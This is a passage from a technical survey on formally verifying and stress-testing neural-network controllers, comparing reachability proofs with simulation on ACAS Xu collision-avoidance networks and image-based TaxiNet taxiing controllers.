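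Each step adds new error factors to a zonotope, and keeping them all usually takes too much computing time. Tools therefore regularly replace the less important ones with a simpler enclosure, which loses some of the dependence.

### Splitting the starting set

If the computed set touches the unsafe set, the verifier can cut the starting set into pieces and analyse each one separately. In the example with $a = -0.5s$, cutting the range from −1 to 1 into $N$ equal pieces gives the bound

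$$\pm\left(0.5 + \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

on the next state, even if the verifier adds separate ranges. The bound is ±1.5 for one piece, ±0.75 for four and ±0.51 for a hundred. In a narrow piece the action hardly varies, so losing its link with the state does little harm. Narrow pieces also improve the other approximations, because fewer neurons can change sign and a polynomial has less ground to cover. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) used splitting to obtain tight bounds from large starting sets.

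Splitting the state space into boxes becomes impractical as state variables are added, because cutting each of $n$ variables into $k$ parts produces $k^n$ boxes. With ten parts per variable, a pendulum with two variables needs 100 boxes, an attitude controller with six needs a million, and a quadrotor with twelve needs a trillion. The taxiing controller that Katz and colleagues studied receives 128 pixels, and just splitting each pixel's range in two would create $2^{128}$ boxes, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. They therefore put a perception surrogate in front of the controller and divided only the aircraft's two state variables, which produced 16,384 cells.

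To limit computation, verifiers usually split only where necessary. In *branch and bound*, the verifier computes bounds for one piece at a time. It sets the piece aside if the bounds prove it safe, stops if it finds a real failure, and otherwise cuts the piece in two and adds both halves to its list. Xie and Alanwar tested a simple version that always cuts the variable with the widest range. On one system with two variables, this method needed two to four pieces with Taylor models. But they warn that if several variables need cutting at once, each round can multiply the number of pieces by up to $2^n$.

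Besides splitting the starting set, CLIPPER can split the set of states at a later time step, or split the range of a neuron so that a ReLU is always on or always off in each half. Akinwande and colleagues compared splits at any step with splits of the starting set alone, using 96 pieces in both cases. On two benchmarks, splitting at any step reduced the volume of the final set by factors of 1.4 and 1.7 and took 15 to 25% more computing time.

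### Working backwards from the unsafe set

A verifier can also begin with the unsafe set and look for the states that lead to it. On a grid, the recursion for $F$ already does this by passing danger backwards from each cell to its predecessors. Without a grid, it is much harder because the verifier can't simply run a network in reverse. A ReLU neuron, for example, turns every negative input into 0, so its output does not determine its input.

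The same state can lead to an accident under one disturbance, such as a particular wind, and not under another. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines two backward sets for any target. The *may* set contains the states from which at least one permitted disturbance leads into the target, and the *must* set contains the states from which every permitted disturbance does.

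Suppose the next state is $0.5s + d$, where the disturbance $d$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the target is the range from 1 to 2. The may set then runs from 1.8 to 4.2, and the must set from 2.2 to 3.8.

For a realistic system, the verifier can only approximate these sets, and what it can conclude depends on whether the approximation is too large or too small. To prove safety, it needs an over-approximation of the may set of the unsafe states. This contains every state from which an accident is possible, so a starting set entirely outside it is safe. If a starting state lies inside it, the verifier can't tell whether that state is safe, because the over-approximation may also include states from which no accident is possible. An under-approximation can't prove safety because it could omit a dangerous state.

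To prove that a system reaches its goal, the verifier needs an under-approximation of the goal's must set. Every state in this under-approximation is certain to reach the goal, though states outside it may reach the goal too. The same kind of set, computed for the unsafe states, would contain only states that are certain to fail, so it could prove a controller unsafe over a whole region at once. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) also computes states guaranteed to lead to a target, to choose a suitable starting set.

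In the example, a verifier might compute a may set from 1.6 to 4.5 and a must set from 2.5 to 3.5. It could then prove that a run from 1.5 misses the target on the next step and that a run from 3 hits it. It could not prove either outcome for a run from 1.7, although that run also misses.

Akinwande and colleagues compute the over-approximation with an algorithm called DRiPy. It uses a mixed-integer program to find the smallest and largest value of each state variable among the states that can reach the target in one step. The program requires bounds on the network and the plant over some region. At first, the only safe choice is the controller's entire operating range, which makes the bounds loose. DRiPy then computes tighter bounds over the smaller box that the solver returns and solves the problem again. It repeats this until the box's volume barely changes or it reaches a fixed number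 of rounds. On a benchmark with six state variables, this repetition made the final set about 200 times smaller.

They compute the under-approximation by guessing a set and then checking it. Their SHARP algorithm shrinks the over-approximated box towards its centre until forward analysis proves that every state left in it leads into the target. CRISP tests many sample states and proposes a large box among those that succeed. CLEAN proposes a large box that contains none of the failed samples, which suits sets with holes. They accept a box from CRISP or CLEAN only after forward analysis proves it correct, so a gap between the samples can't produce a false guarantee. CRISP found the largest certified set in eight of nine tests.

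### Meeting in the middle

FABRIC combines the two directions. It divides the horizon of $T$ steps into $F$ forward steps from the starting set and $B$ backward steps from the target. To prove safety, it checks that

- no forward set overlaps the unsafe set during the first $F$ steps, and
- the forward set at step $F$ overlaps none of the over-approximated backward sets, which cover the remaining $B$ steps.

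Combined forward and backward analysis proves that the system reaches its goal by checking that the forward set at step $F$ lies inside the under-approximated must set of the goal. Splitting the horizon this way gives each computed set fewer steps in which to grow. A backward step usually takes more computation than a forward step, so Akinwande and colleagues used forward analysis for at least three quarters of the horizon.

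Whether adding backward analysis saves time depends on the system. For a model car with four state variables and the largest of three networks, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds to check both safety and arrival. FABRIC, which computed only 3 of the 50 steps backwards, took 409 seconds for safety and 385 for arrival. On an easy benchmark, a cart with a rotating weight, forward analysis took about 3 seconds and FABRIC took 26. On the six-variable attitude benchmark, FABRIC proved safety in 4,182 seconds, compared with 7,223 for forward analysis, but took another 10,659 to prove arrival.

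## Collision avoidance: simulation and reachability on neural versions of ACAS Xu

Several groups have analysed neural versions of ACAS Xu with reachability methods, and others have tested them in simulation. Bak and Tran did both on the same networks under the same assumptions, so their study is close to a matched comparison.

### The 45 networks

The ACAS Xu table stores a score for each of five advisories at 120 million grid points. Each point combines the previous advisory with the six quantities that the system observes, including the distance between the aircraft and the time until they lose vertical separation. *Clear of conflict* commands no turn. The other four advisories command a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. Once a second, the system issues the advisory with the best score.

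Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, first trained one large network, with about 600,000 parameters, to reproduce these scores. During training they penalised an error more heavily if it made the best advisory look worse or another advisory look better, because such errors can change which advisory the system gives. The network chose the same advisory as the table at 98% of the grid points, but took 50 times as long to produce an answer. They therefore divided the data by nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation and five previous advisories, and trained a small network on each of the 45 combinations. Only one small network has to run for each state, so the set of networks is slightly faster than the table.

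### A risk score from simulated encounters

Julian and colleagues tested the large network on the 1.5 million simulated encounters mentioned earlier. The network had a near mid-air collision in 1.27 of every 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.55 for the table.

They tested the 45 small networks separately, on 10 million encounters. With the first version, encounters were a quarter more likely to end in a near mid-air collision than with the table, which they had updated by then. They lowered the rate with two changes to the training data. They removed a penalty that made the scores jump at certain boundaries, since a continuous network represents jumps badly, and added it back by formula after the network had run. They also trained the networks to match the advisories that the table gives after the system's final adjustments to its scores. The final version had 1.451 near mid-air collisions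 per 10,000 encounters and the table had 1.472, a difference of 21 in 10 million encounters if every encounter counts equally.

These risk scores estimate how often collisions happen under one statistical model of air traffic. They are not proofs, and they do not show why a collision happened. Bak and Tran point out that a simulated collision might come from sensor noise or from the controller itself, and that a fast intruder that steers towards the ownship can defeat the system anyway.

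The scored networks also have different weights from those in the later verification studies. Julian and colleagues describe small networks with 45 neurons in each hidden layer, while the networks Bak and Tran analysed have 50.

### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran began with every possible collision and calculated which earlier states could have led to it. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance, a straight-flying intruder and constant speeds for both aircraft, so noise and delay could not explain any collision they found. They considered two vertical settings. In the first, both aircraft fly level at the same altitude throughout. In the second, a countdown runs until they lose vertical separation, and a collision requires them to be less than 500 feet apart horizontally once it reaches zero.

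While one advisory is in force, the ownship turns at a constant rate $c$, and its velocity $(v_x, v_y)$ rotates:

$$\dot x = v_x, \qquad \dot y = v_y, \qquad \dot v_x = -c\,v_y, \qquad \dot v_y = c\,v_x.$$

The intruder obeys the same equations with $c = 0$. All of them are linear, so a matrix multiplication gives the state one second earlier:

$$s_{t-1} = e^{-A_c}\, s_t,$$

where the matrix $A_c$ holds the coefficients for turn rate $c$. Multiplying a set with flat faces by this matrix gives another set with flat faces, without any over-approximation.

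The networks are nonlinear, and the method here relies on the controller rounding the relative position, the heading and the two speeds before it runs a network. One evaluation therefore gives the advisory for a whole cell of states. The analysis needs no network verifier and works for networks of any size or type.

The algorithm then has four steps:

1. Cut the unsafe set into small pieces, each with a narrow range of positions, headings and speeds and a single advisory in force.
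2. Move a piece back by one second, using the matrix for that advisory.
3. List the rounding cells that the moved piece overlaps, and run the network on each. Keep only the cells in which the network really would have issued that advisory. The choice of network depends on the advisory before that one, so repeat this step for all five possibilities.
4. If a remaining cell lies entirely outside the system's operating range of 60,760 feet, report a path from a permitted starting state to a collision. Otherwise, go back to step 2 with the states that remain.

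If no states remain, no run can end in that piece of the unsafe set. Bak and Tran first rounded positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. Combining 4 position squares, 11 ownship speeds, 12 intruder speeds, 240 headings, 5 advisories and 2 vertical settings gave 1,267,200 pieces.

A path found this way is a failure of the rounded system, and the original system might behave differently. Bak and Tran therefore simulate the original networks, without rounding, from a point near the middle of the dangerous starting states. If the aircraft collide again, the failure is real. If they don't, the method halves the rounding steps in turn and searches again.

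### The collisions it found

The method usually found a path to a collision in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors, and the replays on the original networks also ended in collisions. Bak and Tran describe four failures in detail, the last two from later runs over restricted speed ranges.

| Failure | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Course of the encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
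| Late turn | 140.4 | 1,113.2 | The ownship turns as soon as the intruder is in range, but too slowly to escape |
| Tail chase | 114.3 | 1,100.3 | The ownship turns into the path of an intruder behind it |
| Fast ownship | 964.1 | 1,198.4 | The ownship keeps turning right until the countdown ends |
| Slow intruder | 110.8 | 390.1 | The advisory flips from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

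The tail chase is the most troubling of these. The intruder starts 61,462 feet away, almost directly behind the ownship, which is already moving away from the intruder's path. Based on their starting positions and speeds, the aircraft would pass about 4,300 feet apart if both flew straight. The system issues "clear of conflict" for seven seconds, then commands a right turn for almost a minute, until the aircraft are 254 feet apart.

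A risk score can hide such a case. If a system prevents 100 collisions and causes 20 others, the total falls by 80, and the system looks like a clear improvement despite the collisions it caused. Bak and Tran raise this objection to the usual practice of comparing collision counts with and without the system.

The other failures may need different repairs. For the late turn, Bak and Tran propose either a longer operating range, which would probably require retraining, or a new advisory that tells the aircraft not to turn. They think the slow-intruder collision likely comes from the way the networks represent angles. When an intruder crosses directly behind the ownship, its bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both numbers describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. The advisory flips at exactly the step where the bearing jumps.

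In the fast-ownship failure, the aircraft are 498.5 feet apart when the countdown reaches zero, only 1.5 feet inside the limit. They would apparently have stayed outside the limit if the system had stopped commanding the right turn a few seconds earlier.

### A proof for fast ownships

Many of the failures combined a slow ownship with a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for ownships flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They rounded positions to 250 feet and speeds to 50 feet per second. The method checked 3.7 million pieces in about 32 minutes and found no path to a collision from any permitted starting state, for intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200 feet per second.

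This proof covers only the rounded controller, so an operator relying on it would have to install the rounding step in the aircraft. Bak and Tran suggest this could be attractive for certification, because a controller with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table, usually with a small loss in performance.

The proof also covers only the states at whole seconds. Two aircraft flying straight toward each other, each at 1,200 feet per second, get 2,400 feet closer every second. The collision zone is 1,000 feet across, so they could enter and leave it between two checks. Bak and Tran note that standard techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets.

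At slightly lower ownship speeds, between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the rounded system was safe in level flight but not when the vertical separation was changing. Finer rounding then revealed the real collision at 964.1 feet per second.

### The matched simulation test

Bak and Tran then measured how well random simulation would have done. They left out sensor noise and sampled uniformly over the operating range to match the assumptions of their proof. The simulated aircraft started between 60,760 and 63,160 feet apart. Two aircraft can close at most 2,400 feet in one second, the width of this band, so any intruder that enters the operating range must have been inside the band at the previous check. When the vertical separation was changing, the countdown started between 25 and 160 seconds.

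They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters in each vertical setting. The table lists the chances of a collision-free batch, calculated with the earlier formula $(1-p)^N$.

| | Level flight | Changing vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Frequency of collisions | 1 in 88,000 | 1 in 21 million |
| Chance that a batch finds none | 1 in 26 million | 93% |
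| Fastest ownship in a simulated collision (ft/s) | 452.3 | 343.0 |
| Fastest ownship in a collision found by backreachability (ft/s) | 881.6 | 964.1 |

In level flight, simulation is enough to show that the system is unsafe, since practically every batch contains a collision. When the vertical separation is changing, a single batch would most likely contain no collisions. A tester would need to simulate about 64 million encounters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. This figure is rough because it is based on only seven collisions in 150 million encounters. The true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 53 million.

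Simulation also gave a misleading picture of which speeds are safe. In 150 million simulated level encounters, no collision occurred above 452.3 feet per second, but backreachability found a level-flight collision at nearly twice that speed. An engineer relying on the simulations alone might therefore have made the mistake of proposing to allow the system only on faster aircraft. Backreachability did not measure how common such collisions are, which an engineer would want to know when deciding which failure to repair first.

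In the simulated level-flight collisions, the paper reports an average speed of 133.4 feet per second for the ownship and 997.8 for the intruder, yet its text says that a fast ownship and a slow intruder dominated the failures. The intruder figures also contain an error. The paper gives a standard deviation of 147.5, but with that average, the reported minimum of 927.6 and a top speed of 1,200, it can't exceed about 119. The ownship speeds in the table have no such inconsistency.

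Most of the simulated encounters would have been harmless even without avoidance maneuvers. From 62,000 feet away, the 500-foot zone around the ownship spans less than 1 of the 360 degrees, so if both aircraft flew straight, only about 1 random encounter in 390 would bring them within 500 feet of each other. A batch still contains a few thousand such encounters, but only about 17 collisions happened per batch in level flight, so the networks clearly prevent most collisions.

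Good average performance can hide serious failures in other controllers too. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), a policy performed very well on average, and only verification revealed that it was vulnerable to unlikely wind disturbances.

### The HorizontalCAS proof

Julian and Kochenderfer had earlier proved a related system, HorizontalCAS, safe without rounding its inputs. They built it as an open-source example because some of the ACAS X systems were still under development and not public. They fixed the ownship's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185, which left each network with three inputs. They also replaced the distance and bearing with the intruder's coordinates, because the original inputs led to loose bounds on the aircraft's motion during verification.

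The forward analysis on a grid produced a proof. The computed reachable set stopped changing 115 seconds after the loss of vertical separation and never came closer to the ownship than 1,046 feet, more than twice the required distance. The proof also worked when the intruder first appeared well inside the sensor range, as long as the ownship could still fly straight for 24 seconds and stay 2,000 feet away from it. The proof failed when that time was reduced to 20 seconds.

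The guarantee holds only if both aircraft follow their turn rates exactly. With even a slight tolerance, the computed set reached a collision. Julian and Kochenderfer then trained new networks that issue advisories more often, and proved these safe with a tolerance of 0.2 degrees per second. They could not prove safety when both aircraft had the same speed, because the over-approximation let the intruder get closer than it really could. Allowing for 5% error in the measured position also prevented a proof, and made the network analysis about a hundred times slower. None of these failed proofs shows that a collision could actually happen.

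Bak and Tran repeated the analysis at the same two speeds with their own method and the larger ACAS Xu networks. They proved all 38,400 pieces safe in 60.6 seconds on 128 virtual processors. That is at most about 2.2 processor-hours, compared with 227 for the HorizontalCAS network queries. The tasks differed, however. Bak and Tran's backreachability method examined only states that could lead to a collision and evaluated rounded inputs one at a time, whereas Julian and Kochenderfer bounded the networks' output over every cell of the grid.

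Where the two analyses overlap, with the ownship at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, neither found a possible collision. In all four failures that Bak and Tran describe, the intruder is the faster aircraft, so a proof at that one pair of speeds does not rule them out.

### Proofs for selected encounters

Two other studies used forward reachability on the unrounded ACAS Xu networks, but only for a limited set of encounters in level flight.

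Clavière and colleagues fixed the ownship's speed at 700 feet per second and the intruder's at 600. The intruder could start anywhere on a circle of radius 8,000 feet around the ownship, with any heading that took it into the circle. They divided the circle into 629 arcs and the headings into 316 ranges, which gave 198,764 starting boxes. If the analysis could not prove a box safe, they split it into eight smaller ones and tried again, up to twice.

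After about 12 days on a 24-core machine, Clavière and colleagues had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe. The share was only about 75% for intruders approaching from the front left or front right, and 85 to 100% for other directions. The remaining 9.7% of states were neither proved safe nor shown to be unsafe. Clavière and colleagues did not search these states for real collisions, though they propose combining their method with such a search in future. They also suggest that an aircraft could use the map of results to switch to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in an unproved region.

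Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, chose ten encounters, including a head-on approach, several approaches from the side and two tail chases. Each has a fixed heading and speed for both aircraft, but the ownship's starting position can vary by 5,000 feet to either side and by 200 feet forwards or backwards. They analysed the five networks for level flight with two tools, NNV and nnenum, both based on star sets. Both tools verified all ten encounters, but NNV averaged about 39 hours per encounter and nnenum less than 3 minutes. Part of the difference arises because nnenum replaces the aircraft's equations of motion with a linear approximation derived from simulations. Its results therefore depend on the quality of that approximation.

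The two tools did not analyse exactly the same closed loop. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran 1,000 random simulations of each encounter in both tools, and the results were almost identical in most cases. In one tail chase, however, the ownship's position differed between the tools by up to about 1,100 feet, and the results for the head-on approach also differed clearly. They traced the disagreement to a step where the tools issued different advisories, perhaps because of small numerical differences between their aircraft models.

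Manzanas Lopez and colleagues contrast their complete proofs with the 75% that Clavière and colleagues reached for approaches from the side, but the two studies used different conditions. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues fixed one heading in each of their ten encounters and updated the advisory every two seconds, whereas the earlier study covered all headings that enter the circle and updated the advisory every second.

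These successes do not conflict with the collisions that Bak and Tran found. One of the ten verified encounters is a tail chase in which the intruder flies at 900 feet per second and the ownship at 462.6, starting 43,736 feet apart. The tail chase that ended in a collision was outside the verified region because the intruder was faster, the ownship flew at a quarter of that speed, and the aircraft started farther apart.

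### Guided search on ACAS Xu

Published studies that apply adaptive stress testing to ACAS X use versions with the original tables. Lee and colleagues obtained prototypes from the US Federal Aviation Administration and searched for likely collisions involving two or three aircraft. They also compared ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it is meant to replace, using a differential search for encounters where one system fails and the other does not. They gave their results to the development team. No published study appears to have applied adaptive stress testing to the 45 neural networks.

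*MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021), however, applied another kind of guided search to a neural version of ACAS Xu. It adapted fuzzing, a software-testing method that repeatedly makes small changes to earlier test inputs. The tool changes only the starting state of an encounter, then lets the encounter run without interference. It favours starting states where a small change has a large effect on the controller's total reward, and it keeps a changed state for further use if the reward falls or the resulting run looks unlike earlier ones. In 12 hours, it found more than 80 collisions.

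*Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) compares a rebuilt version of MDPFuzz with random testing, which the original study had not done. Each method ran 5,000 tests with each of five random seeds. On ACAS Xu, guided search found more collisions than random testing. A simpler version of the tool, which ignored how unusual a run was, found 2.75 times as many collisions as the full version, but its results varied widely between seeds. The methods also seemed to find largely different collisions, so the method that found the most did not make the others redundant.

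These counts can't be compared with Bak and Tran's, because the encounters in the two studies must differ considerably. In the replication, even random testing found collisions within a small number of tests. At a frequency of 1 in 88,000, 5,000 tests would have only about a 6% chance of finding one.

Search and verification have given matching results on the same networks for single decisions. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) reports violations of two open-loop properties, each on one of the 45 networks, and the verifier nnenum also found both properties violated in those cases.

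Uniform random sampling is a weak baseline to compare with backreachability, and a guided search might do much better on the encounters that Bak and Tran studied. They assume no disturbances during the flight, so the starting state determines the whole run. That state consists of five numbers in level flight and six when the vertical separation is changing, which is a far smaller search space than the long sequences of disturbances that stress testing usually searches. An optimiser could start with aircraft on a collision course, which random sampling rarely draws, and adjust these numbers to reduce the minimum distance between the aircraft. The main difficulty would be that a small change in the starting state can lead to a different advisory and so change the flight path abruptly.

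## Image-based taxiing: stress testing and generative-model verification of TaxiNet controllers

Unlike the ACAS Xu networks, a taxiing network receives a camera picture, which a plant model can't supply. One group tested such a network in a flight simulator that draws the pictures, and another group proved it safe after replacing the camera with a neural network. The two results seem to conflict because the analyses allowed different pictures.

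### The task and the networks

In the X-Plane 11 simulator, a Cessna 208B taxis at 5 metres per second along a runway at Grant County International Airport. A camera on its right wing takes a picture once a second. The controller may use only these pictures, and it fails if the aircraft gets more than 10 metres from the centreline. The aircraft's state consists of its sideways distance from the centreline, $p$, and its heading error, $\theta$.

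For their stress tests, Julian and colleagues made the pictures very small so that a verifier could handle the network. They cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converted the rest to greyscale and divided it into 128 squares. Each square became one pixel, with the average brightness of its 16 brightest original pixels. They then shifted the brightness of the resulting 8-by-16 image so that its mean was always 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, which helps the network cope with changes in lighting. The network has only 32 ReLU neurons. It produces estimates $\hat p$ and $\hat\theta$, from which a fixed rule computes the rudder command:

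$$r = 0.015\,\hat p + 0.008\,\hat\theta.$$

This network came from Stanford, and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) calls it TinyTaxiNet. The original TaxiNet is a much larger network that Boeing developed for the same purpose. It has 24 layers and was tested against different requirements, so a result about one network doesn't carry over to the other.

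### Stress testing with worst-case pixel noise

Julian and colleagues began with 400 ordinary simulations, 100 in each of four cloud conditions. The aircraft started up to 5 metres from the centreline and up to 20 degrees off course, at a random time between 9 am and 3 pm. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was never much more than 1 metre from the centreline and always had a heading error below 2 degrees. If none of these runs failed, the earlier formula gives an upper bound of 0.75% on the failure probability under these conditions.

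Real taxiways also have skid marks, puddles and paint spots, so the next experiment disturbed the images. Let $f(x)$ be the rudder command for image $x$. At each step, the attack adds the noise $n$ that solves

$$\max_n\ f(x+n) - f(x) \quad \text{subject to } |n_i| \le \delta \text{ for every pixel } i,$$

or the noise that minimises the same difference, which pushes the aircraft the other way.

The network verifier Marabou finds this noise. It checks whether any noise within the limit $\delta$ can change the command by at least $\varepsilon$, and if so, it returns an example. Because Marabou can't maximise the change directly, Julian and colleagues ran ten queries at once, with evenly spaced values of $\varepsilon$. They kept the interval between the largest achievable change and the smallest impossible one, which cut the interval to an eleventh of its width, and repeated the procedure until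 it was narrower than 0.003.

AST then chooses only the strength and direction of each push. The table gives the results of tree search from a single start near the centreline, where the search chooses at each step between full-strength pushes in either direction.

| Largest pixel change $\delta$ | Failure found | Steps to failure | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | no | | |
| 0.027 | no | | |
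| 0.028 | yes | 26 | −125.8 |
| 0.029 | yes | 24 | −123.0 |
| 0.035 | yes | 21 | −147.9 |
| 0.040 | yes | 11 | −98.1 |

A change of 0.028 is less than 3% of the range from black to white. The controller may still be unsafe at 0.027, because Marabou's guarantees cover only single images and the search over sequences is incomplete.

Constant pushing in one direction drives the aircraft off the left side of the taxiway when $\delta = 0.040$, but not when $\delta = 0.035$. At 0.035, the search found that swinging the aircraft to the right first and then pushing it sharply left carried it over the edge. When the search could choose among six pushes of different strengths, the aircraft swung back and forth across the centreline until it left the taxiway.

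AST didn't always find the most likely failure here. The six-option search still included the two full-strength pushes, so it could have found the 21-step failure in the table. Instead, it returned a much less likely 46-step failure, with a log-likelihood of −249.5.

All these failures are extremely unlikely under the assumed noise model, which draws $\delta$ from a normal distribution with mean zero. The reported log-likelihoods are consistent with a standard deviation of 0.01. The most likely failure in the table therefore requires 11 consecutive disturbances of four standard deviations, and the chance of 11 disturbances at least that large is below 1 in $10^{46}$. But the model treats the noise in successive images as independent, whereas a real skid mark or dirty lens would affect many images in a row. So the experiment is better evidence of where the controller is weak than of how often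 it would fail.

To test whether the verifier was necessary, Julian and colleagues replaced it with random sampling. At each step they tried 5,000 random noise patterns, which took about as long as Marabou, and used the one that changed the command most. With $\delta = 0.035$, the aircraft never got more than 5 metres from the centreline. A rough calculation shows why random noise does badly. If all 128 pixels affect the command equally and each random change is uniform between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, most of the changes cancel out, and the best of 5,000 patterns typically produces only about a fifth of the worst-case effect.

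The failures also had an understandable cause. The noise darkened the lines along the taxiway's edges, and it had a much larger effect when the aircraft crossed the centreline between two painted dashes. Julian and colleagues tested this explanation by replaying the same attack policy from different points along the taxiway. Runs that crossed the centreline between dashes reached the edge, and the others stayed on the taxiway.

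### Replacing the camera with a generator

To replace the camera in their proof, Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network. In this kind of training, one network generates images while a second tries to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves against the other. The finished generator is a function

$$g(p, \theta, z_1, z_2),$$

which outputs an 8-by-16 image. The latent variables $z_1$ and $z_2$ stand for everything that can make two pictures differ when $p$ and $\theta$ are the same, such as how far along the runway the aircraft is. According to Akinwande and colleagues, the first generator had 2.76 million parameters, and Katz and colleagues trained a simpler one with 232,000 to imitate it, so that verification would be feasible.

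They then connected the generator's 128 outputs to the controller's 128 inputs. The result is a single network that takes four numbers and returns the estimates $\hat p$ and $\hat\theta$. The steering angle, in degrees, and the aircraft's motion follow from

$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta, \qquad \dot p = v \sin\theta, \qquad \dot\theta = \frac{v}{L}\tan\phi,$$

where the speed $v$ is 5 metres per second and the distance $L$ between the front and back wheels is 5 metres. The controller updates $\phi$ once a second, and the analysis advances the motion in steps of 0.05 seconds.

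Each of the 16,384 grid cells is about 0.17 metres wide and 0.47 degrees high. For each cell, a network verifier bounds the steering angle over all positions and headings in the cell and all permitted latent values. Suppose the aircraft is about 5 metres from the centreline and parallel to it, and the generator's images lead to position estimates between 4 and 6 metres. If the heading estimate is right, the steering angle lies between −3.0 and −4.4 degrees. One second later, the heading has changed by about the same amount. The range of possible changes, combined with the height of the original cell, spreads the possible headings over five or six rows of the grid. The method described earlier then marks every cell from which a chain of successor cells can reach the runway's edge.

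Katz and colleagues proved that, from most starting cells on the runway, the aircraft stays on it. They also computed the reachable set forwards from all starts within 10 metres and 10 degrees of the centreline. The set shrank towards the centre and stopped changing after 16 seconds. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) repeated the baseline analysis in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, where it took 22 seconds to converge. Their tighter method reduced the final set from 661 cells to 240.

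The unresolved cells lie near the runway's edges, and some of them must contain real failures. An aircraft that starts 9.9 metres from the centreline and points 10 degrees outward would drift to about 10.3 metres before turning back, even if the network estimated its position and heading perfectly. That start also lies inside the set from which the analysis proved convergence, so proving that an aircraft ends up near the centreline does not prove that it stays on the runway throughout.

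### What the generator leaves out

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never draws a certain kind of real picture, the verifier never considers how the controller reacts to it. Katz and colleagues therefore report *generator recall*, which measures how much of the range of real pictures the generator covers. A common way to compute such a measure is to generate many images $g_j$ and draw a ball $B_j$ around each one, with a radius equal to the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the generated images. For $N$ real pictures $x_i$, generator recall is then the share that falls inside at least one ball:

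$$\text{generator recall} = \frac{1}{N}\,\Big|\Big\{\, i : x_i \in \bigcup_j B_j \Big\}\Big|.$$

Low generator recall suggests that the proof omits many realistic images, and even high recall, though reassuring, doesn't extend the proof to the camera. A real picture inside a ball only resembles a generated image, and in the stress tests, pixel changes below 3% could cause a failure if they had the right pattern. Akinwande and colleagues measured a typical pixel error of about 0.04 for the smaller Katz generator, which reproduces the pictures less closely than their own later surrogate. If that figure uses the same brightness scale, it is larger than the 0.028 that was enough for a failure, although a generator's errors don't usually line up in the worst possible way.

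The generator can also produce images that no camera would. Its images had visible artefacts at more extreme values of $z_1$ and $z_2$, so Katz and colleagues restricted both variables to between −0.8 and 0.8. Without this limit, the verifier would have had to account for the controller's response to such images, and might have reported failures caused by them. The smaller range makes the proof easier, but it can also exclude some realistic images, which may make the proof less representative.

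### Why the stress test does not refute the proof

Julian and colleagues used stress testing to find cases in which the aircraft left the taxiway, while Katz and colleagues proved that a controller of the same kind keeps it on the runway. Both results can be correct because the two studies used different setups.

| | Julian and colleagues | Katz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | X-Plane pictures with worst-case noise | Generator images only |
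| Aircraft motion | X-Plane | Equations for $p$ and $\theta$ |
| Control law | Rudder: $0.015\,\hat p + 0.008\,\hat\theta$ | Steering angle: $-0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta$ |
| Starting states | One near the centre for tree search, many for deep Q-learning | All cells of the grid |
| Failure | More than 10 metres from the centreline | Same |

The stress tests and the verification differ most in the images they consider. The noise can change each of the 128 pixels independently. The generator has four inputs, so its images form at most a four-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space, and almost every noisy image lies off that surface. A proof about images on the surface does not constrain how the controller behaves on images off it.

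The proof partly accounts for the gaps between dashes. The generator's inputs don't include the aircraft's distance along the runway, so it can represent a gap only through its latent variables. The verifier allows these variables to take any permitted values at every step. If the generator can produce images of gaps, the proof therefore covers even runs in which every image shows a gap. In the stress tests, though, a gap led to failure only in combination with the noise.

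The networks are probably the same. Katz and colleagues write that they verify the controller from the 2020 study, but only comparing the two sets of weights could confirm this. The 2020 network begins with a convolution, while Cai and colleagues describe the joined network as fully connected. These descriptions are compatible because a convolution can be rewritten as a fully connected layer with the same output.

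The control laws differ. A position error of 1 metre has the same effect on the command as a heading error of 1.9 degrees in the stress tests and 1.7 degrees in the proof. The stress tests and the proof also use different models of the aircraft. Even with identical network weights, a sequence of images that causes one closed loop to fail might not cause the other to fail.

One could match the studies by running AST on the Katz model and letting AST choose the latent variables. AST should then find no failure starting from any verified cell. If it found one, one of the programs would contain an error. One could also add pixel noise to the generator's output and repeat the proof. A proof at $\delta = 0.02$, where the stress test found no failure, would add new information.

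### Mapping failures with the simulator's own pictures

In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) used images directly from X-Plane instead of the generator. They studied the same aircraft taxiing task and kept the steering rule from Katz and colleagues, but used a different network that takes 360-by-200-pixel colour images.

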